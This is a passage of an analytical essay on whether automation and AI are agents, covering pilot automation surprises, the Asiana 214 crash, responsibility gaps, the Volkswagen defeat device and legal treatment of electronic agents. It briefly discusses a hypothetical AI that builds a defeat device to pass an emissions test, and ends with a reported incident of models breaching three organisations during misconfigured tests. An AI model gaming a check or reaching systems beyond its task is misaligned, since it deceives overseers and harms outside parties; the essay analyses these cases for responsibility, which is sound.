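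Instead of asking for a single verdict, one can describe a system along several dimensions. The philosopher Leonard Dung, as Fourie reports, uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Here is a rough comparison of three systems on those dimensions:

| | Fixed altitude hold | Learned flight controller | Language-model system with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Holds one stored target | Seeks reward over a whole flight | Pursues many kinds of task that users set |
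| Autonomy | Runs unattended by a rule that an engineer wrote | Runs unattended by a rule that it learned | Chooses its own steps after a request |
| Efficacy | Moves the elevator | Moves the elevator and sets the power | Changes whatever its tools can reach |
| Planning | None | None, unless it has a model to look ahead with | Makes and revises plans |
| Intentionality | Two stored numbers, at most | Learned states that track the flight | Disputed |

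The table shows why the language-model system seems so much more like an agent than the altitude hold does. But the three systems don't rank in the same order in every row. An altitude hold can run for hours without help, while a language-model system may stop after ten minutes to ask a question. The last row wouldn't settle anything for a philosopher such as Searle, who would deny that any of the three has real intentionality.

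### Which differences could be differences in kind

The criteria disagree about particular systems, and they disagree in ways that have little to do with software:

| Criterion | Fixed altitude hold | Matchbox player | Learned controller, frozen after training | Language-model system with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No | Yes, over many games | No | Depends on what counts as its rule |
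| Dretske: behaviour that learning explains | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin: learning that is sensitive to later effects | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on its training |
| *Agency as a functional kind*: models of what each action would lead to | No | No | Only if it looks ahead | Yes, if it compares results before it acts |

Most of these verdicts come from applying the criteria to new cases, and the criteria's authors might disagree with some of them. By Butlin's criterion, for example, a set of matchboxes and its bead-moving routine can be an agent, while a modern image classifier is not. Each move the matchbox machine makes affects the positions it will face later, and the operator adds or removes beads for every move in a game according to how the game ended. Butlin says that a similar method, which records the total reward after each action over many complete runs, is enough for agency.

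Running without control is a matter of degree, and so are all of Dung's dimensions. Adaptability looks like a difference in kind at any one level of abstraction, but whether a system has it can change as the observer adds detail. Two other criteria are better candidates. Butlin's is learning from the consequences of one's outputs, which isn't just more of what AlexNet does. The one in *Agency as a functional kind* is comparing possible futures, which isn't just more of what a control law does. But Butlin says a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its behaviour, and both criteria put some software in the same category as the thermostat.

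Moral autonomy might also mark a difference in kind. Johnson and Noorman think it does, and that people have it but no artefact does. If they are right, moral autonomy distinguishes software from people but not from other artefacts.

Learned software does differ from the matchboxes in being harder to understand. Anyone can open a matchbox and count the beads, but nobody can work out a large neural network's behaviour from its numbers. Dennett's intentional stance may therefore be the only practical way to predict that behaviour, whether or not the network is an agent.

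## What pilots gain and lose by treating automation as an agent

Pilots have only seconds to predict what their automation will do, too little time to work through its program, so describing it by its goals is an obvious short cut. Such descriptions also come naturally to people. Viewers saw a chase in Heider and Simmel's moving shapes, and an airliner's automation gives stronger cues because it moves the controls, changes its own settings and keeps working while the crew do something else.

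In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who study how people work with machines, report how flight crews talk about automation. Pilots describing incidents asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", or protested "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." These quotations are paraphrased, and the list builds on earlier work by Earl Wiener (not the Norbert Wiener of the 1943 paper). Woods and Sarter also quote a joke that defines an agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that its user has to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person".

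If the joke is right, pilots talk about the automation as an agent because they can't see how it works, and talking this way may result from confusion without adding to it. It also doesn't prove that pilots believe the automation has motives, since an electrician can ask "Why did it do that?" about a fuse box without believing that the fuse box has any.

### What surprises pilots

An airliner's flight management system can fly a whole route. Pilots type in a sequence of altitudes, speeds and turning points, or dial single targets into a panel. The current mode determines which target the system follows and how. The mode can change without anyone touching a control, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

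For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times the system had surprised them and features they didn't understand. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had surprises to report may have been more likely to answer. Wiener had earlier found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and the 737 pilots' ratings were broadly similar. These figures measure the share of pilots who reported surprises, not the share of flights on which surprises occurred.

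Some of the commoner difficulties were:

| What pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| The system rejected data they typed in | 54 |
| They couldn't follow the logic of automatic climbs and descents | 38 |
| The mode changed without a command | 28 |
| They didn't understand features they rarely used | 14 |
| They lost track of which target was active | 10 |
| A change on one page of the computer didn't carry over to another | 9 |

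The largest group of surprises arose because the airline was using three versions of the software, which needed some entries in different formats. These surprises have little to do with agency. But in several of the others, the system did something that a colleague with the same instructions probably wouldn't have done.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They complied but didn't change the cruise altitude they had typed into the flight management system. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew tried to work out why. When they did start the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. A copilot who had heard the controller would have known that the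 plan had changed, but the system had only the typed altitude.

Speed could cause similar trouble. Pilots who entered a lower cruise speed might think they had told the aircraft to slow down, but the entry changed only the cruise page. The descent page still contained the old, higher speed, so the aircraft sometimes accelerated at the start of the descent.

The unexpected mode changes give more reason to doubt that better automation will remove the problem. The 737-300 guards against the climb into a stall that the FAA chapter warned about. If too steep a climb or descent takes the airspeed out of range, the system abandons the commanded rate and changes to another mode. A sensible pilot would do the same, yet most of the 28 reports of uncommanded changes concerned this protection, because it could change the aircraft's vertical speed dramatically without anyone asking for it.

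Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in fifteen three-hour simulator sessions. The pilots had almost no difficulty with the basics after the early sessions, but later struggled with unusual situations. A pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle, which controls engine power, does during take-off and climb, but not apply that knowledge to an abandoned take-off. A rough description was therefore enough for routine flying, and its gaps showed only when something unusual happened.

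How well pilots understand the automation depends greatly on the event. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour. The share of answers that were complete and correct ranged from 19% for one case to 86% for another. A training department would learn more from the results for each case than from an overall assessment of pilots' understanding.

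### The "powerful and independent agent"

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) tested pilots in simulations of complete flights on the Airbus A320, which had more highly automated controls than the aircraft in earlier studies. Pilots still made mode errors and were still surprised by the automation. They also seemed to intervene late, or not at all, more often than in the earlier studies when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely linked to one another.

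A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the device is in. Typing a password with caps lock on is a minor example. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes, so Woods and Sarter think it misleading to call it simply a human error or a machine failure.

They find that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, when its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and when its displays give them little idea of what it is doing or will do next. Crews usually discover that the system isn't doing what they expected from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, there may be little room to recover.

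"Independent" in the title of the A320 study means roughly operational autonomy, and "powerful" refers to how much the system can do to the aircraft. A system can be both without having beliefs or intentions. The experiment examined the effects of the automation's design, so it can't show whether thinking of the automation as an agent helps or harms pilots.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the crew were landing by eye.

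According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was well above the normal approach path when it was five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change.

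This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have selected. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports that less than a minute earlier the pilot had selected 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft would climb if he abandoned the landing. The aircraft was now below that height, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and doesn't control speed. The change appeared on the pilots' displays, but none of the three noticed it.

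At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and it was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. Roger Cox, one of the investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed between the speed first dropping below 137 knots and a pilot pushing the thrust levers forward. By then the speed was 109 knots. AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, gives a speed of 103 knots three seconds before the impact.

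All three pilots told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) quotes the pilot flying as believing it was "always working", and FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" that it had not maintained the speed.

His expectation had some basis. The 777's autothrottle has a feature, usually called "wakeup", that engages it automatically if the speed stays below a minimum for one second. Wakeup would have brought the aircraft back to 137 knots, but it doesn't work in HOLD mode.

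The table compares what the crew expected with what a pilot who understood HOLD would have predicted.

| Moment | "It will keep our speed" | Description by modes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot pulls the levers to idle | The autothrottle will resume control of the speed | It changes to HOLD and leaves the levers at idle | The levers stayed at idle |
| The speed reaches 137 knots | It will add power and hold 137 | It does nothing, so the speed goes on falling | The speed fell below 137 |
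| The speed is well below 137 knots | It will wake up and restore 137 | Wakeup is unavailable in HOLD | The speed was 109 when a pilot added power |

Cox points out that the autothrottle worked exactly as its designers intended. An essay on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, mentions the crash after recalling the theme of Norbert Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.*: a computer does what it is programmed to do, which may not be what its users want and expect.

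### Whether agent talk was to blame

The NTSB attributes the pilot's error to a "faulty mental model" of the automation's logic. The evidence doesn't establish that the crew crashed because they treated the machine as a colleague. A pilot can misunderstand how a system works without attributing beliefs or desires to it, just as someone can wrongly expect a dishwasher to resume its cycle after a power cut without thinking that the machine has desires.

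The misunderstanding also had ordinary causes. Cox says Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise demonstrated wakeup without showing what could prevent it. Many other 777 pilots didn't know about the exception either. One Asiana instructor had run into it several times and warned his students, including the pilot who was flying. The warning evidently wasn't enough, which fits Sarter and Woods's finding that pilots can know how a system works and still fail to use that knowledge in an unfamiliar situation.

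A pilot could even have predicted the autothrottle's behaviour correctly by attributing a belief to it. Boeing introduced HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust for a while without switching the autothrottle off. When a pilot moves the levers, the autothrottle's motors disengage, so "it thinks I want to handle the power myself" predicts that the engines will stay at idle. But a pilot who didn't know about HOLD had no reason to choose that belief over "it knows we want 137 knots", which sounds more natural. As with the altitude hold, the intentional description gives the right prediction once somebody has consulted the design.

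The belief that something else was looking after the speed probably did more harm by drawing the crew's attention away from it than through the prediction itself. Rosenkrans reports that William Bramble, who investigated the accident with Cox, said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. If those times run from the moment the speed dropped below 137 knots, and it fell steadily, the aircraft was down to about 120 knots when the instructor noticed and 113 or less when the pilot flying did. Their instruments showed the speed throughout, but people look at what they expect to need, and these pilots were tired and had a landing clearance to obtain, a checklist to complete and a steep descent to correct.

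Trusting a human colleague can have the same effect. The pilots were a team in the full sense, and Rosenkrans reports that each of the two at the controls thought the other was responsible for deciding to abandon the landing.

### Automation as a team member

Woods and Sarter nevertheless recommend making automation "a team player". They mean that designers should make it behave in some of the ways that make a good colleague easy to work with, not that pilots should imagine it is a colleague.

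In Woods and Sarter's best example, ice builds up unevenly and one wing begins to lose lift. The autopilot can compensate by moving the controls further and further, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human copilot would have mentioned much earlier that keeping the wings level was taking more and more effort. Woods and Sarter therefore want displays to show when the automation is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action, and when different systems are competing for the same control surface.

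They also want pilots to be able to redirect the automation while it works. With many systems, pilots can only leave the whole task to the machine or take all of it back, often while the situation is getting worse. Members of a good team can correct one part of a colleague's plan and leave the rest.

These reasons are persuasive, but Woods and Sarter base them on accidents, simulations and interviews that show what goes wrong. They don't report a trial in which a more team-like design reduced errors, and they say designers will have to build prototypes to find out when a signal should appear and how strong it should be. They also warn against voice alerts that "talk too much" and against simple fixed-threshold alarms, which often go off too early or too late.

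Asiana 214 had such an alarm, a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight. According to AIN's timeline, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started only about four seconds before impact. The NTSB suggested an alert that accounts for speed, height and the time the engines need to respond. Woods and Sarter's copilot would have spoken up at 130 knots for the same reasons, but an engineer can build the alert without using the idea of a copilot.

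The same is true of the altitude hold with a jammed elevator. An engineer could add a rule that displays a warning if the system has been commanding a climb for five seconds while the aircraft sinks. The rule compares two numbers, and the pilot needs only the warning. Asking what a good colleague would say is a useful way to come up with such a rule, and that is perhaps the most useful thing about comparing automation to a colleague.

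In *Trapped by Automation Policy*, Cox calls the automatic flight system "just a tool" and says that pilots are sometimes better off not using it. Asiana had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended more manual flying. Calling the system a tool reminds pilots that they can choose not to use it, but does little to prepare them for the system changing mode by itself. A pilot who had thought of the autothrottle as a tool that keeps the speed at 137 knots would have been just as surprised.

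The recommendation to make automation a better team player is compatible with the reminder that it is a tool, because the first is for designers and the second is for pilots. Designers can learn from good colleagues what the system should display, but pilots still have to know when to stop trying to make it work. Woods and Sarter describe crews who persisted too long with a mode that wasn't doing what they wanted, when they could have switched to a more direct one or flown the aircraft themselves. Someone in a training department told them that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

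### When the short cut works

Pilots save effort by describing the automation in terms of its goals instead of learning how it behaves in every combination of modes. A hypothetical system with six modes for climbing and descending, five for turning and four for engine power would have 120 combinations if the modes could be combined freely. The description "It is trying to reach the altitude I selected" covers a large share of them and is usually right on an ordinary flight.

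A pilot who predicts what the automation will do from the goal it seems to have will be right as long as the active mode connects the system to that goal and the usual means of reaching it are working. Most of the surprises in Sarter and Woods's survey happened when one of these conditions failed. One crew, who had levelled off at 29,000 feet, were relying on a plan that no longer fitted the flight. Another crew, whose aircraft accelerated into the descent, had changed one target and left another in place. A person who shared the pilots' aim would have coped in such cases, so the more a pilot thinks of the system as sharing that aim, the less reason the pilot sees to check it.

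A reader loses very little if she is wrong about a news program that classifies her as a cyclist. A pilot on final approach has much more to lose from being wrong about the automation but, unlike the reader, has a mode display to check.

The statement "it will keep our speed" is true of the 777's autothrottle in its speed mode, when it keeps the selected speed, but false in HOLD. The instructor on Flight 214 nearly restored the speed mode by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching one back on. According to the NTSB, if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and held 137 knots. They were never both off at once, so the crew's description of the autothrottle remained false for the rest of the flight.

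## What agent talk does to blame and responsibility

The crew of Flight 214 needed a correct description of the autothrottle while they were flying. After an accident, courts, employers and the public also use descriptions of machines to decide who is accountable for the harm. Some critics think calling a machine an agent helps the people behind it escape blame. Others think those people really are less responsible when a machine acts on its own.

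Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, takes the first view. Like Popa, he stresses that the goals of AI systems come from people. He says that calling such systems independent agents only diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and use them. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and Rehak argues for it without measuring where people direct their attention.

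### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the second view its best-known form and its name, the "responsibility gap". His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for devices. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator learns what a device will do from its instructions, whether written or just understood, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer.

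Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement:

- A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
- A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does on a particular occasion.
- Therefore, neither of them is responsible for what it does on that occasion.

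One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have foreseen the delay. The lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works and not a defect.

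In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This seems more important than he allows. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the building's lifts make 2,000 trips a day and that one trip in 100,000 leaves someone stranded for half an hour. The manufacturer can't predict when this will next happen, but it can expect about seven cases a year. It could add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited for five minutes. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but the manufacturer can know that it should add the rule without that guarantee.

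### Where the argument needs an agent

Matthias says his argument doesn't depend on whether machines are really intelligent, because the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship. None of the premises above is about agency, but without a premise about agency, the step from lack of control to lack of responsibility is weak.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) concludes that a machine challenges human responsibility only if people's lack of control results from some significant autonomy or agency in the machine. Nyholm's reason is that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that works at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she could not predict or control that harm.

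An invented case shows why blame for a harm might depend on whether another agent was involved. A woman lends her brother a ladder, and he uses it to burgle a house. If she had no reason to suspect him, the burglary is his responsibility, because he decided to commit it. If the wind had instead blown the ladder through a neighbour's window, there would be no other agent to hold responsible, and people would ask only how carefully she had secured it.

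A machine would create a responsibility gap only if it were enough of an agent to relieve people of responsibility but not enough of one to bear any itself. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes autonomous weapons this way. Sparrow thinks they would act for their own reasons, so neither programmers nor commanders could fairly answer for what the weapons did. He also thinks the weapons couldn't suffer from punishment, so holding them responsible would make no sense either.

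Familiar agents that can't be held responsible for their actions, such as small children, don't usually relieve other people of responsibility. If a man hands a loaded gun to a four-year-old, nobody excuses him because the child pulled the trigger. The child is an agent on the standard account, and the man couldn't have predicted exactly what would happen, but he is still responsible. Someone who believes that learning machines create a responsibility gap has to explain why their owners should be excused when this man isn't.

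Nyholm's condition needs a qualification, because lack of control can excuse people even when no agent is involved. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes and a sandstorm blocking the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame. But this is an ordinary accident, and societies already deal with accidents through taxes and insurance. The responsibility gap troubles people because they think somebody ought to answer for the harm but nobody can.

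### Machines under supervision

Nyholm accepts that automated cars and military robots are agents, but denies that they act independently. He distinguishes several levels of agency by what a system can do. The simplest agents pursue goals based on representations of their surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, some of them under the supervision of an authority that can stop them or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend what it did or change it. An automated car reaches the level of supervised, rule-following agency, but it isn't a responsible agent because it can't discuss, for example, whether it should have overtaken a lorry.

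Nyholm then compares the car to a child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own initiative. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it his way, the two are acting together, even if she does nearly all the work. Nyholm thinks the car is like the child raking leaves, because other people choose its destination and the traffic rules. He also imagines a child with a gun robbing a bank on an adult's initiative and under the adult's supervision. The adult is responsible, and Nyholm thinks a person who supervises a machine is in a similar position.

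The main question then is which person is responsible. In February 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck its sensors hadn't detected, killing the man in the car, and Tesla said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who was supervising the car, who could have stopped it, whose preferences its driving style followed, who could best observe its behaviour, and who understood how it worked.

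These questions work well for the program that picks a reader's news. The reader can stop using it, but the company sets its aims, monitors its results and understands it better than she does. If the program starts filling her page with quack cures, most of the answers suggest that the company is responsible.

Holding a supervisor responsible works less well when her role is mainly nominal. Nyholm reports Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that nobody could fairly expect the person inside to stay alert enough to prevent one. Even the trained crew of Flight 214, who were watching an approach to landing, took many seconds to notice that their speed was falling. A company that relies on a supervisor has to give her a realistic chance to notice a problem and respond to it. Otherwise, saying that the human was in control can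 be as misleading as saying that the machine decided.

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees with most of Nyholm's verdicts but not with his explanation (Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*). When two people go for a walk together, each intends that *they* go for a walk, unlike two people who happen to be walking side by side. An automated car can drive its passenger home without having to intend that they drive home together, and the passenger simply uses it to get there. Köhler concludes that being supervised by someone isn't enough for acting together with them.

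Köhler's alternative is that people are responsible for machines as they are for other instruments, including animals. Someone who sells attack dogs has to train them properly and warn buyers of the risks, and a police officer who uses one has to keep it away from bystanders. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a passer-by, Köhler sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine. He thinks it is reckless to send an armed robot into battle knowing that nobody can predict what it will do. But the harm was an accident if the risk was small and everyone took proper care.

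Köhler's explanation is better than Nyholm's because it gives the same answer whether or not the machine is an agent. People can agree about who should have tested the brakes without first agreeing about what the car intends. It also explains the bank robbery, since the adult would be just as guilty if he had sent in a trained monkey.

Neither account removes every difficulty. De Jong (2019) replies to Nyholm in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that worries about responsibility gaps remain justified when several people are involved with a machine but aren't clearly working together. For example, a car's owner, its manufacturer and the engineers who update it may each have contributed a little to a crash. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility among them and accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine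 altogether.

Blame is also only one of the things that can be lacking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If a program misdiagnoses a patient, for example, the hospital might compensate her in full although none of its doctors can explain the diagnosis. That would settle its liability but not meet her reasonable demand for an explanation.

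### The Volkswagen software

The wrongdoing in the Volkswagen emissions case depended on software that the company's engineers wrote. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device". The software used sensors to detect when a car was being tested for emissions and switched on the equipment that reduced them. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, and emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit.

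Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the Volkswagen case to show how people and artefacts can produce a result together without sharing the responsibility for it. In what they call "triadic agency", a user delegates a goal to a designer, who creates an artefact that brings about the result. Top management was the user in this sense, the engineers were the designers and the defeat device was the artefact. All three were necessary for the fraud, but only the people had intentions, and Johnson and Verdicchio know of nobody who suggested that the software was responsible.

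The analysis also makes it harder for one group of people to shift blame onto another. Management said that the engineers had acted on their own when they realised the engines would never pass. But management had set the goals for performance and emissions, and had apparently created a company in which engineers were afraid to report failure. An account that mentions only the people who wrote the code leaves out management's role.

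Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to make the car pass the test without making it more expensive. The AI produces a defeat device, and management learns only that the car has passed. They say that investigators should turn to the people who commissioned and built the AI, and ask whether anyone considered that it might find an illegal solution or told it to keep within the law.

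This variation is harder than they suggest. Somebody meant to deceive the regulator in the real case, but perhaps nobody did in the imagined one. Without that intention, which made the original scheme a fraud, a prosecutor would probably have to settle for a charge of negligence. Tracing the software back to human decisions will always lead to people who helped cause the harm, though they may have done nothing wrong.

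They hold only people responsible because they regard responsibility as a way of getting people to behave well, so they think it belongs with those who can make bad results less likely. Blaming the AI designer wouldn't give a car company any reason to check its next one. This argument would still apply if a machine turned out to have intentions. They deny that one could have them in the way people do, but admit that they have no decisive evidence against the view that mental states are computational.

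### Experiments on the wording of accidents

Several experiments have tested whether the wording of an account affects how much people blame someone. In the best known, reported in *How much for a transitive?* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky compared "agentive" sentences, in which a person is the subject of a transitive verb, with "non-agentive" ones, which say only that an object changed.

In the first study, students read about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". The students rated her blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay for. In the second study, participants also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The third study was about the 2004 Super Bowl, where a dance move by Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's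 breast on live television. Some participants only read about the incident, and others also watched a video of it, before or after reading.

| Event and participants | Judgment | Agentive wording | Non-agentive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire, 236 students | Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| | Her payment | $935 | $689 |
| Restaurant fire with a panel's rating, 179 students | Her payment | $731 | $578 |
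| Super Bowl, 589 people online | Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| | Share due to chance | 34% | 43% |
| | Timberlake's fine, out of $550,000 | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The differences are substantial, but wording mattered much less than what participants believed about the facts. In the second study, changing the panel's rating from 1 to 7 raised the average payment by about $549, compared with $153 for the change in wording. There is also reason for some caution about the fines in the third study, because more than half of all the answers were zero.

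Readers may also have reasonably treated the wording as information about the cause, rather than just reacting to grammar. "She toppled the candle" means Mrs Smith knocked it over, whereas "the candle toppled" leaves open whether somebody else bumped the table. The Super Bowl study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the wording affected even people who had seen the video.

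Later studies give the effect mixed support. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies with a large sample of Americans and confirmed the results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, extended their work to other accidents and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on the penalty in any. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found that both the wording and the race of the person in the story affected American undergraduates' judgments of blame and liability.

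A judgment people have already made can also affect their choice of words. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional used more agentive verbs, and those who used agentive descriptions tended to assign more financial responsibility. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined over 22,000 accounts that people had posted to an online forum for others to judge. Posters whom the forum judged to be in the wrong differed from the rest in how often they used the passive and made themselves the subject or object of a sentence. The wording may have influenced the forum's judgments, or people who are in the wrong may write differently.

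Critics of agent talk worry that it shifts blame from people to artefacts, but none of these studies tests that. Mrs Smith and Timberlake are people, and the agentive wording increased the blame they received. It doesn't follow that "the autopilot descended too early" reduces the pilot's blame. In the Super Bowl study, when Timberlake's share of the blame fell, most of the difference went to chance, and the wording didn't affect how people judged Jackson or the broadcaster.

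After an AI-generated portrait sold at Christie's for $432,500, Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied how people assign responsibility for such art in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They first found that people who saw an AI system as more humanlike gave it more responsibility for a picture. They then described the AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. The agent wording reduced the artist's share of responsibility and increased that of the technologist who had developed the system.

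That result supports part of what Rehak fears, since the agent wording did take responsibility away from the person using the system. But some of that responsibility moved to the developer, whom the tool wording tends to hide. The participants judged imaginary pictures, and people may assign blame more carefully when somebody has been hurt. *Who Is to Blame?* reports earlier research in which users tended to hold a virtual agent more responsible when it looked more autonomous, which gives some reason to expect a similar effect.

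### "Electronic agents" in law

Lawmakers have called software an "agent" for decades without making any software liable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. A federal statute of 2000 recognises such contracts as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

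The 1999 act also recognises a difference between software and a human representative. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can sometimes cancel the order if the seller's program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. A human assistant would probably have asked whether she meant to order 100. The rule gives sellers a reason to add a similar check to their programs.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which the UN's trade law commission drafted for states to adopt, uses the term "automated system" instead of "agent". The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't, its actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out. Under an optional provision, if a shop's program offers a £900 laptop for £9 and the shop couldn't reasonably have expected this, a buyer who knew or should have known that the shop didn't expect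 it may not be able to insist on the price.

Courts need to decide whose knowledge counts when programs deal with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades in B2C2's favour at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the argument after considering what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote its trading software. That approach was reasonable for software that followed fixed rules. If a program had learned its own trading strategy, its programmer's state of mind would be much weaker evidence of why it made a particular trade.

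*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's wrong answer about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares after a grandmother's death, and it said a passenger could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

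The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

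Air Canada's argument wouldn't have worked even if the chatbot had been an agent in the ordinary legal sense. A company is often liable for what its human agents tell customers, which is much of the reason the law of agency exists. To avoid liability, the airline would have needed the chatbot to be independent of it, and nothing in the case suggested that it was. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how chatbots work, so it would apply equally to a far more capable one.

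Since January 2026, California has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in court by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, so the question of fault remains open.

### One incident in two wordings

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests of the models' capabilities. That sentence describes the events in two ways. The models are the subject of the active verb "breached", and "misconfigured" describes a fault in the tests.

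| Wording | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The model breached three organisations" | There were victims; the model's own behaviour led to the breaches; the model is capable of this | Who set up the test; who gave the model its task and its access; who should have been watching |
| "The evaluation was misconfigured" | The conditions that made the breaches possible; a mistake that people can correct and check for | Who made the mistake; the harm to outsiders; why the mistake led to breaches and not just to a failed test |

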